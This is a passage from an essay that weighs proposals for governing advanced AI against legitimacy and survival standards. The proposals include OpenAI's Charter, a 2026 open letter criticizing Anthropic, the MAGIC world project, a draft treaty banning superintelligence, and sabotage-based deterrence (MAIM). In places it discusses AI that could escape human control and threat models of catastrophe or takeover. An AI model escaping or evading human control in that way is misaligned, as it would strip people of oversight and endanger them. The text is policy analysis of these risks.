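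This would be centralization without coercion, since no law would close OpenAI and it would choose which project to help. But OpenAI would also be the only judge of whether the other project shared its values, was careful enough and was close to AGI. A company that has raised billions of dollars to build AGI has an obvious reason to answer no to at least one of these questions. In an October 2025 commercial agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, OpenAI accepted that an independent panel would check any announcement that it had reached AGI, but the Charter gives the public no similar check.

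An honest judge would also struggle, because labs hide their progress from each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The promise is least useful when the race is close, because each company can then believe that it is ahead and that the others should stop.

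Keeping the promise would remove only one competitor, and in the race models most of the benefit comes from the last merger. The clause would therefore do the most good if every leading developer adopted it, but they would then need to agree on who was ahead. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to stop competing, could also be an obstacle.

OpenAI and Anthropic once discussed merging, though not because of the Charter's trigger. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's board, having just dismissed Altman, approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about taking Altman's place and possibly combining the companies. Amodei declined. A few board members could have reshaped the industry that weekend without consulting outsiders.

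It is unclear whether the promise still stands, because OpenAI published a new statement of principles in April 2026 and the Charter has no rule for amending or replacing it. The promise was never very firm, since it is a published intention rather than a contract, and OpenAI can drop it without anyone's permission. It is weak by the legitimacy standard even if OpenAI keeps it, because two companies would decide between themselves who should build the most powerful technology in the world.

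### The dispute over Anthropic

The Charter assumes somebody can recognize a safety-conscious company. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, has the strongest reputation for being one, but in November 2026 a large group of well-known people said it didn't deserve that reputation.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it, according to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*. The signatories make three claims:

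- Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first".
- It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".
- It "is not a safe AI company", and people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

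At least 80 people had signed by the day of publication, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The published list includes the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and several moral philosophers. Hendrycks says the signatories disagree on almost everything except the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

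Guillaume Verdon, another signatory, wants AI built as fast as possible, while Soares wants the United States and China to supervise advanced chips together. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI has proposed an international body that would run the world's only AGI project. Dossier, in a hostile opinion piece, uses his proposal to argue that Anthropic's critics want centralized control too. Some of them clearly do. They object to who would hold that control and who would have authorized it. This is a fair distinction, but it means the statement isn't a general case for keeping AI development spread out.

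Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian report, notes that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the text too strong, and that Hendrycks said some organizations agreed privately but feared losing funding or damaging relationships. The wording also seems to have varied, since Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that isn't in the published text.

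Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment, so this account relies on its other statements. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has also described a "middle way" in which Anthropic tries to build the technology carefully and make rivals compete on safety. He argues that refusing to build it would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes him hoping to become "the pre-eminent company" so that Anthropic can "pull the ecosystem along with us".

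### How well the charges hold up

The charge that Anthropic is pursuing recursive self-improvement is well supported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Amodei answers that the company could go much faster and puts the difference into safety. He compares it to driving at 90 miles an hour when the car can do 200, but he also said the car used to do 60.

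The charge about weakened pledges is also right, except for the word "quietly". Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if competitors continued. In February 2026 it published a new policy, and a co-founder defended it in an interview with *Time*. Anthropic now says it will consider a delay if it is in the lead and thinks continuing would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. It also promises regular risk reports and safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'. It argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

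The evidence for the lobbying charge is more mixed. Anthropic suggested changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally supported it. In 2025 it supported SB 53, a California law on disclosing safety practices. The Center for AI Safety thinks Anthropic backs rules it already meets and resists rules that would limit its plans. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answers a similar critic by listing costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive.

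Both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree mostly about how one more strong competitor affects the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' AI has a 15 percent chance. If the careful company stays small and has a 20 percent chance of winning the race, the total risk is 13 percent. If it competes hard and raises that chance to 60 percent, the total falls to 9 percent. But if competing hard also makes everyone hurry, raising the two risks to 10 and 20 percent, the total is 14 percent. METR's finding shows that Anthropic is moving faster, but not how much that speeds up its rivals.

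### Who controls Anthropic

The signatories' other worry is power, and here the evidence is unusually good because Anthropic had to describe its control structure to investors. In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), it calls that structure "novel". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of other people it affects, and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares come in five classes:

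| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
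| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NPR reports that the trust picks four of the seven directors and the founders effectively pick the other three.

The trust is the main check on the founders, but it can be dissolved. NPR reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders would have to agree, so any one founder could block it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to release a risky model. Mowshowitz also thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust, and he sees its role as good governance more than AI safety.

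This design gives control to a few people whom customers, governments and most shareholders cannot remove, which protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to cut safety spending. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their own successors. If the insiders are as careful as they say, the structure could therefore do well by the survival standard and still do badly on authorization and accountability.

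Anthropic's record doesn't yet show how careful it would be if caution meant falling permanently behind. Stavros Gadinis, who studies law and business at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust helped the company delay Mythos for several months, but that it felt it was ahead at the time. Its new policy on delays also depends on being ahead.

### The kind master

Anthropic has powerful competitors, so it is far from being a single project. But suppose that it, or any other company, became one and never abused the position. It keeps its AI under control, charges fair prices and turns nobody away without a good reason. By the survival standard, this would be an excellent result. The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the best-known argument that something would still be wrong.

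In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if the party can do it at will, without anything forcing it to consider the interests of those affected. Pettit thinks a slave whose kind master lets him do what he likes is plainly still unfree. One common view implies that the slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts, because it holds that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

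The sole developer meets all three conditions:

1. **It can interfere.** If nearly all mental work depends on its systems, it can ruin a business, a newspaper or a political party by cutting off access. Its AI might also let it overpower a government.
2. **Nothing outside it controls how it uses this capacity.** Customers can't go to a competitor. A legislature could pass a law, but it might depend on the company's systems to enforce the law. The company's own trustees can restrain it, but a master who takes advice from friends he chose is still a master.
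3. **The choices are ones people would otherwise make for themselves**, such as what to publish, what to sell and whom to vote for.

None of these conditions requires abuse, so the company's good behavior can't remove the domination. The domination would also affect people before any abuse happened. A journalist might drop a critical story because her paper can't work without the company's AI, and a senator might soften a bill. Nobody at the company would have threatened them, and perhaps nobody there would even know what they had done.

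Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference, reply that the chance of interference already captures what is worrying about a master. If the company is almost certain never to cut anyone off, people have lost very little freedom, and if it is likely to, their view can explain the loss. Pettit answers that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, since flattery makes interference less likely. That seems wrong, because having to flatter somebody is part of being unfree. This is a good answer, but it shows only that the loss is real, not how much it should weigh against a lower risk of extinction. Anybody who thinks the company would prevent extinction can accept Pettit's answer and still choose the company.

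There is also reason to doubt that the company would stay kind. Some people compare a single AGI project to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which the wise wizard Gandalf refuses to take because he fears what he would do with its power. The same could happen without magic, since people behave well partly because they depend on others of similar power who can refuse to deal with them. A sole developer would no longer need anyone's goodwill, and its position would attract people who want power for its own sake. Unlike Pettit's argument, this is only a prediction about how the company would behave.

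The company may have earned its position by selling things people wanted, which is normally a fair way to become influential. But customers who buy a coding assistant don't agree to let the seller govern them, and people who never bought anything have agreed to even less.

### Competing companies dominate people too

The domination argument might also count against having several competing companies, because they too hold power that the public can't check. Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and signed the statement, makes this point about the whole industry in *Anthropic delenda est*. Elmore thinks it is evil for anyone to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and without the public's consent.

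Competition helps protect customers from domination, because a customer who can switch companies doesn't have to please any of them, just as a worker with several possible employers doesn't have to flatter the boss. But it doesn't reduce the domination people face as potential victims of a catastrophe. If any of five companies could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a farmer in Kenya is exposed to the decisions of all five and can't escape by changing suppliers. So a sole developer is worse for people as customers, but it may be no worse for them as potential victims, and it is better for potential victims if having one developer lowers the risk.

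Niko Kolodny, one of the philosophers who signed the statement, has raised a deeper difficulty for Pettit. Enough people acting together could always overpower anyone, so if the mere capacity to interfere is domination, everyone is always dominated. A natural reply is that a crowd of strangers who haven't organized can't really exercise that capacity. That reply is much more convincing for millions of citizens than for three chief executives who know each other. Pledges by rival companies to slow down together might be good for safety, but they are also evidence that those companies can act together.

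### Authority earned by results

Another reply is that a company which prevents catastrophe has earned the right to decide. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority supports this. In his view, one party can have authority over others if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directions than by relying on their own judgment. Everyone has reason to avoid extinction, and if the company knows far more about AI than anyone else, following it might be the best way to do so. Gadinis told NPR that the companies understand their models better than anyone, so society has to work with them.

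Raz also thought that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. That limits what the argument can justify. Knowing how to test a model for dangerous behavior would give the company a claim to be followed on testing, but not a claim to decide who gets rich from AI, which armies may use it or what children should learn from it. A sole developer would end up deciding all of these through its prices and terms of use.

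The results would also be hard to check. If there is no catastrophe, the company can say its caution prevented one, and its critics can say none was coming. Patients can compare a surgeon's record with those of other surgeons, but a sole developer's record could not be compared with anyone else's. The company could earn authority through its results only if outsiders could inspect its work, which would require it to have already given up some control.

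### Power with an end date

The last reply is that the control could be temporary, with one careful company leading through the most dangerous years and then letting others back in. The republican tradition Pettit draws on has a precedent. In an emergency, a Roman consul could appoint a dictator with great power for at most six months. Machiavelli thought the office did Rome no harm as long as dictators came to it by lawful means and couldn't abolish the other offices. It stopped being safe when men backed by armies took it. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC without a time limit, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

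The Roman dictatorship worked because someone else appointed the dictator and the rest of the state stayed in place to make sure he left. Even a successful dictator was also not much stronger after six months than when he started. An AI company might be far stronger by the end of its term, because its systems would have kept improving and everyone else would have come to depend on them. Its promise to give up control would therefore become harder to enforce as the day it fell due approached.

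Anthropic's founders haven't set a date for giving up control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that their special share will disappear once most of them have left, after which the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. That limits how long the founders can control the company, but the new directors wouldn't be any more accountable to the public than the old ones.

On this point OpenAI's Charter, though vague, looks better. A company that has chosen to help a rival could insist on conditions before handing anything over, such as an expiry date, outside inspectors and the right to take back its staff and computers. The Charter doesn't mention these conditions, but its case-by-case agreements could include them. The conditions would still protect the public only if the helping company wanted them to, and the two companies could agree to cancel them. For the expiry date to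 bind both companies, a government or some other outsider would have to control something that neither could do without, such as the data centers.

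## One world project and the ban on all others

A treaty could give governments the outside control over data centers that no company can be trusted to accept voluntarily. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that countries jointly set up a single secure, safety-focused laboratory for advanced AI and outlaw every other attempt to develop it.

The ban would work by limiting compute. Only MAGIC could train a model using more than about 10²⁴ *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Cloud companies would have to refuse larger training runs, and governments would check that other governments were enforcing the rule. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues want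 to act before training because a system may gain dangerous abilities while it is still learning, and inspecting the finished model would then be too late.

MAGIC would first try to match existing models using designs it could prove safe, and only then slowly build more capable ones. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet that such designs work.

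The laboratory would be cut off from the internet. It would monitor its scientists' private lives for signs of trouble and threaten them with prison for leaking. It might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. One reason for the secrecy is that safety research can itself be dangerous. A technique that gives a small model the abilities of a large one might be a safety advance inside MAGIC, but anyone who stole it could apply it to the largest models.

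Any country could join MAGIC and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share. Most members would take part in the ban but not in the secret research, because MAGIC's work would be harder to protect if more people had access to it.

### What the proposal leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't consider whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They imagine the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans, which could then grow into a treaty.

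They also don't say who would govern MAGIC, how its members would vote or who could dismiss its managers. A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), claims that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But the proposal is compatible with one vote per country, votes weighted by money, or a committee of two superpowers, and a citizen of Indonesia would have very different amounts of influence under each. MAGIC's authorization, accountability and fairness therefore depend almost entirely on choices nobody has made.

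### What a worldwide ban would need

The most detailed plan for enforcing a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out, article by article, a treaty that would stop everybody until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. The treaty wouldn't set up a world project, but MAGIC, or a project run by a smaller coalition, would need many of the same enforcement measures to keep rivals out.

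The ban has to be worldwide because a partial one wouldn't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could modify one with more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors.

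To enforce these limits, members would have to know where the chips were. Within 120 days they would register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a banned run on a cluster that size would be very slow. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small unregistered cluster could still do modest experiments.

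That calculation holds only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years it would have fallen by a factor of about 59,000, and a single H100 could do the equivalent of today's banned run in under five hours. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond to better methods by lowering the limit, but a limit low enough to keep up would mean policing ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would instead ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. They say they dislike this but see no other way to make the ban last.

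Other parts of the plan deal with cheating. Members could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Intelligence agencies would watch for secret projects, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If all else failed, a member could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a project.

These measures would coerce three groups of people on very different terms:

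| Who bears the coercion | What they would face | Did they agree? | Where could they appeal? | How long would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and researchers in member countries | Limits on training, chips and research, with penalties | Only through their government | National courts, if independent | As long as their country stays in |
| Member countries | Foreign inspectors, and rules that two members can change | Yes, when they joined | A council of the United States and China | No end date; leaving takes a year and costs them their large chip clusters |
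| Countries outside the agreement | No AI chips, sanctions, and perhaps sabotage or attack | No | Nowhere under the agreement | As long as the agreement lasts |

### Companies and researchers

Governments already ban companies from building some things, and the limits on training and chips would be a strict version of that. Owners could keep their chips, though they might have to move small clusters into a larger data center and use them remotely. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The companies have also not asked the public for permission to risk catastrophe, so they would have a weak complaint if a legislature stopped them without asking.

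The limits on research are harder to justify, because they restrict what people may study, publish and teach. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member country and monitor where they worked. Governments would set the penalties, and Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

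There is an American precedent in the law that, since 1946, has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. It is unsettled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Bomb design was a small field that most scientists could avoid. Machine learning is now part of ordinary work in medicine, engineering and many other subjects, so officials would have to make far more decisions about what is forbidden. The draft exempts research on specific applications, but a better way of training a medical model may also improve the training of general ones.

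An American researcher could challenge such a decision in court, but a Chinese researcher would have much less chance because China's courts answer to the Communist Party. The agreement would give both governments a new reason to monitor scientists, and only some of them could challenge abuses.

### Countries that join

Member countries would have agreed to the rules, which is the main requirement of the legitimacy standard, but only two of them would control the body they were agreeing to. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could act only when all its members agreed. The council could invite others to join but wouldn't have to. It could also amend the agreement without the consent of the other member countries, which could submit suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

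So a country might join because it accepted a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and later find itself bound by one of 10²¹. Buchanan and Keohane's test requires ongoing consent, which normally means that a member who dislikes the new rules can leave. A country could leave this agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable all its large AI clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard because a country that withdrew to race toward superintelligence would be dangerous and might lead others to follow. This is a good reason for the rule, but it means that leaving would badly damage any country that has come to rely on AI, which makes that country's continued consent less meaningful.

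Because the council would have to act unanimously, either superpower could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. Baruch insisted on removing this kind of veto in 1946. The two countries could still spy on each other and act on what they found, so a violation wouldn't go unpunished. The veto would matter most when a smaller member accused one of the superpowers.

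Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects who actually has power over AI and because a small council can respond quickly. They are probably right that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. But the plan's case on survival then depends on China, whose consent adds little legitimacy under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which relies on the consent of democracies that respect rights. A council of democracies would be more legitimate by that standard, but it would leave out one of the two countries it most needed to restrain.

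### Countries that refuse

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips first. Members would also need permission to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. If a country refused to sign, its whole electronics industry could depend on an authority it had no part in.

If a country then tried to build superintelligence, members could attack. The draft calls such attacks "Protective Actions" and requires credible evidence and a proportionate response. Members should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow the government, and must say publicly what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

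These limits are better than none, but the country under attack couldn't enforce them. As a nonmember, it couldn't use the agreement's dispute process. The Executive Council would review each attack afterward, but a superpower that had made a mistake could block the council from saying so. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons, and they found no stockpiles. A secret AI project might be harder to identify from outside than a weapons stockpile, since the same data center can train a forbidden model or run a legal one.

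The best justification for coercing a country that never consented is that it would be endangering everyone else without their consent. Nobody has a right to take a 10 percent chance of killing people in other countries, so stopping a country from doing so wrongs nobody, just as police may disarm a man firing into a crowd even if he never agreed not to shoot. The argument is strong if the danger is real and that government is causing it. It doesn't justify the restrictions on phones or amending the rules without asking. It also applies to MAGIC, the project the ban would exempt, which would have no more right than anyone else to build an AI that had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction.

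### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might stop each other's projects without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers are already roughly in this situation, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

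If one country tries to get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, because they would be at its mercy if it succeeded and in danger if it lost control of its AI. They might secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data center. Since every country can expect this, the threat should deter them all from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping the threat credible and limited by making clear which actions would provoke which response, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of the data centers to avoid false alarms.

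They reject both ideas that MAGIC combines, a halt and a single project. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because treaties fail if nobody can verify them or threaten force. This is a fair criticism of MAGIC, which relies mainly on refusing to sell chips to outsiders. It applies less to the Scher draft, which relies heavily on inspections and allows force. They also think that a single American project would provoke an attack. A project run jointly by China and the United States would remove that motive, since neither would need to bomb a laboratory where its own scientists worked. A "world" project without one of them would carry much the same risk as the American one.

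The main worry about MAIM is that it may be unstable. Barnett and Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that each side needs to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very good at resisting hackers and spies, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which could start a war between nuclear powers. Better security would therefore make MAIM more dangerous, but every project needs security to prevent theft of its weights.

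MAIM is worse than a treaty on every question in the table. Nobody agrees to it or can appeal it. It lasts as long as the rivalry does, and the harm would fall partly on people who live near a data center or rely on its services. Its one advantage on the legitimacy standard is that no single country gains unchecked power over others that can retaliate. That protects perhaps a few governments. Nigeria, for example, can't sabotage an American or Chinese project, so it would have to hope that the two superpowers deterred each other.

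### If nobody can build it safely

MAGIC's apparent advantage on the survival standard is that it would stop every other project. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including an official body, currently knows how to make superintelligence do what people want. If they are right, the exempt project is itself dangerous, and a treaty that eliminated its competitors would not prevent the disaster.

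MAGIC would reply that it won't build a system until it can prove the system safe. If it kept to that rule and never found a proof, its members would in effect be under an outright prohibition, though they would still have a research laboratory. So the choice between MAGIC and prohibition depends largely on whether the rule would hold, and there are reasons to doubt it. The people best able to judge a proof would work for MAGIC and might have spent years hoping to go ahead. Secrecy would keep independent scientists from checking their work. Governments that had paid for the laboratory would want results, and a country that feared the treaty was collapsing might want them quickly.

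The laboratory could also shorten the race that followed a collapse. Its staff would know more than anyone else about building advanced AI, and a country that seized the site would get its computers and model weights. The Atomic Development Authority would have had the same problem with its plants. Under an outright prohibition, a country that wanted to cheat would have to start with older models and researchers who had spent years on other work.

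Waiting has risks too, because secret projects can evade a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exempt project that starts building now has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a secret project has a 4 percent chance of causing one first. The total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.80, or about 23 percent. Now suppose that everyone waits 20 years, which reduces the official project's risk to 2 percent but gives secret projects a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the meantime. The total falls to 1 − 0.85 × 0.98, or about 17 percent, so waiting is safer. If a weaker ban raised the risk from secret projects to 30 percent, the total would be about 31 percent, and building now would be safer.

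The main question is therefore whether safety knowledge improves faster than the ban weakens. Scher and colleagues think a long halt gives researchers the best chance, but they accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also warn that delaying a ban makes it harder to enforce. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't yet good enough at AI research for ordinary use to be a serious problem, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's work suggests that inspectors might now also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is harder.

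Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, now emphasizes prohibition. His *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time* in September 2026, urged governments to "act now to prohibit superintelligence" instead of waiting for another warning (Miotti, 2026). Three years earlier, a paper he co-wrote described MAGIC's aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". The two positions could be compatible if governments prohibited superintelligence now and left a laboratory to work on weaker systems. But a campaign for prohibition doesn't have to persuade anybody to trust a new world monopoly.

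Prohibition also has a legitimacy advantage, because the rule is the same for everyone and no group gets to own the most powerful technology, but the problem of who enforces the rule remains. Scher and colleagues reply to the charge of authoritarianism by pointing out that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That is a strong argument against continuing the race but a weaker defense of giving two governments the final say for decades, since other countries might reasonably prefer a ban with a larger council.

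### A world project as the way out of a ban

A world project could also come after a ban instead of alongside it. Scher and colleagues list conditions that might allow the ban to end, such as years of success in research on making AI follow human intentions, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. On this view, the project would be allowed to build only after the hardest problems look solved.

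*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares this condition with other ways of deciding when to relax a limit on compute. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that a few non-members might still develop frontier AI, and that members cannot switch off each other's chips. He judges each condition by whether it tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell when members have met it, how much sovereignty it preserves, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

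The creation of a world project does well on only one of these, since it would be easy to tell whether the project existed. A joint project could balance speed and caution better than rivals can, but it would still have to decide when to proceed, so its existence would be only indirect evidence that AI had become safer. Finke rates the condition medium on accuracy and low on both sovereignty and precedent. Creating an organization that might become more powerful than any of its members would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and few governments would want such an organization. A ban that lasted until a world project existed might therefore never end. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

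Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for continuing that cover rogue AI, misuse and severe social disruption, and members would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave in exceptional circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

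This is a much lighter form of coercion than an agreement with no end date and a year's notice. Members would have to renew their consent, and a government that came to distrust the arrangement could leave without giving up its chips. But the restrictions would probably be weaker when they mattered most. Companies could spend the fifth year preparing to train much larger models, as Finke notes about fixed time limits in general. If it takes 20 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, members would have to resist that pressure repeatedly. Finke also says he wouldn't include a right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. That might make the ban safer, but it would remove the protection members have against its misuse.

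### The nuclear and biological precedents

Supporters of a ban can reply that none of this coercion is new. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections to show that they aren't making nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for surprise inspections. States have also used force against countries they thought were getting too close to a bomb. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

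The reply is right that sovereignty doesn't include an unlimited right to build weapons of mass destruction. Most governments accept this, and nearly all of them have signed the treaties. A worldwide ban on dangerous AI would extend this principle, so its scope alone doesn't make it tyranny.

The principle covers the use of force much less well. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense against an armed attack, and the draft interprets that right to allow attacks on a country that hasn't attacked anyone. Many governments reject that interpretation. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. So past attacks on nuclear sites don't show that other states regarded them as legitimate.

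Scher and colleagues say the precedents show only that such measures are possible, not that they will work. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and all have nuclear weapons, while North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006 despite international pressure. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and kept a huge secret program. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a surprise inspection. The world has survived a few extra nuclear powers and a stock of unused biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence might end it, so their ban would have to work much better than the treaties it copies.

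Nuclear inspections also rely on inspectors being able to weigh uranium and on few businesses needing it highly enriched. AI doesn't meet these conditions. AI chips come closer than AI models do, because they are physical and made in a small number of factories, but millions of people use the services that run on them. A ban would burden the public more than the nuclear treaties did, and governments would face more pressure to loosen it.

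The precedents also favor prohibition over an exempt project. The Biological Weapons Convention has no privileged members, and no international laboratory may develop the weapons on everyone's behalf. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does exempt the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967, which promised in return to negotiate toward giving up their weapons. More than half a century later, all five still have them, and none has signed the newer treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 95 countries have signed.

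## A coalition project with weighted votes: the Intelsat model

In 1964 the United States took a majority of the votes in Intelsat, the organization that owned the first global network of communications satellites, and promised to renegotiate the terms later. New terms in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. The promise was closer to a deadline than the Non-Proliferation Treaty of a few years later, which set no date for the five nuclear powers to give up their weapons. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks a group of democracies could build AGI in a way similar to Intelsat.

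### How Intelsat worked

The American government could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962. COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed up. The government wanted partners mainly for propaganda. It was losing the space race, and a shared network that also reached poor countries would look much better than an American monopoly. If the government had done nothing, AT&T would probably have built the network, and its planned satellites would have served mostly rich countries.

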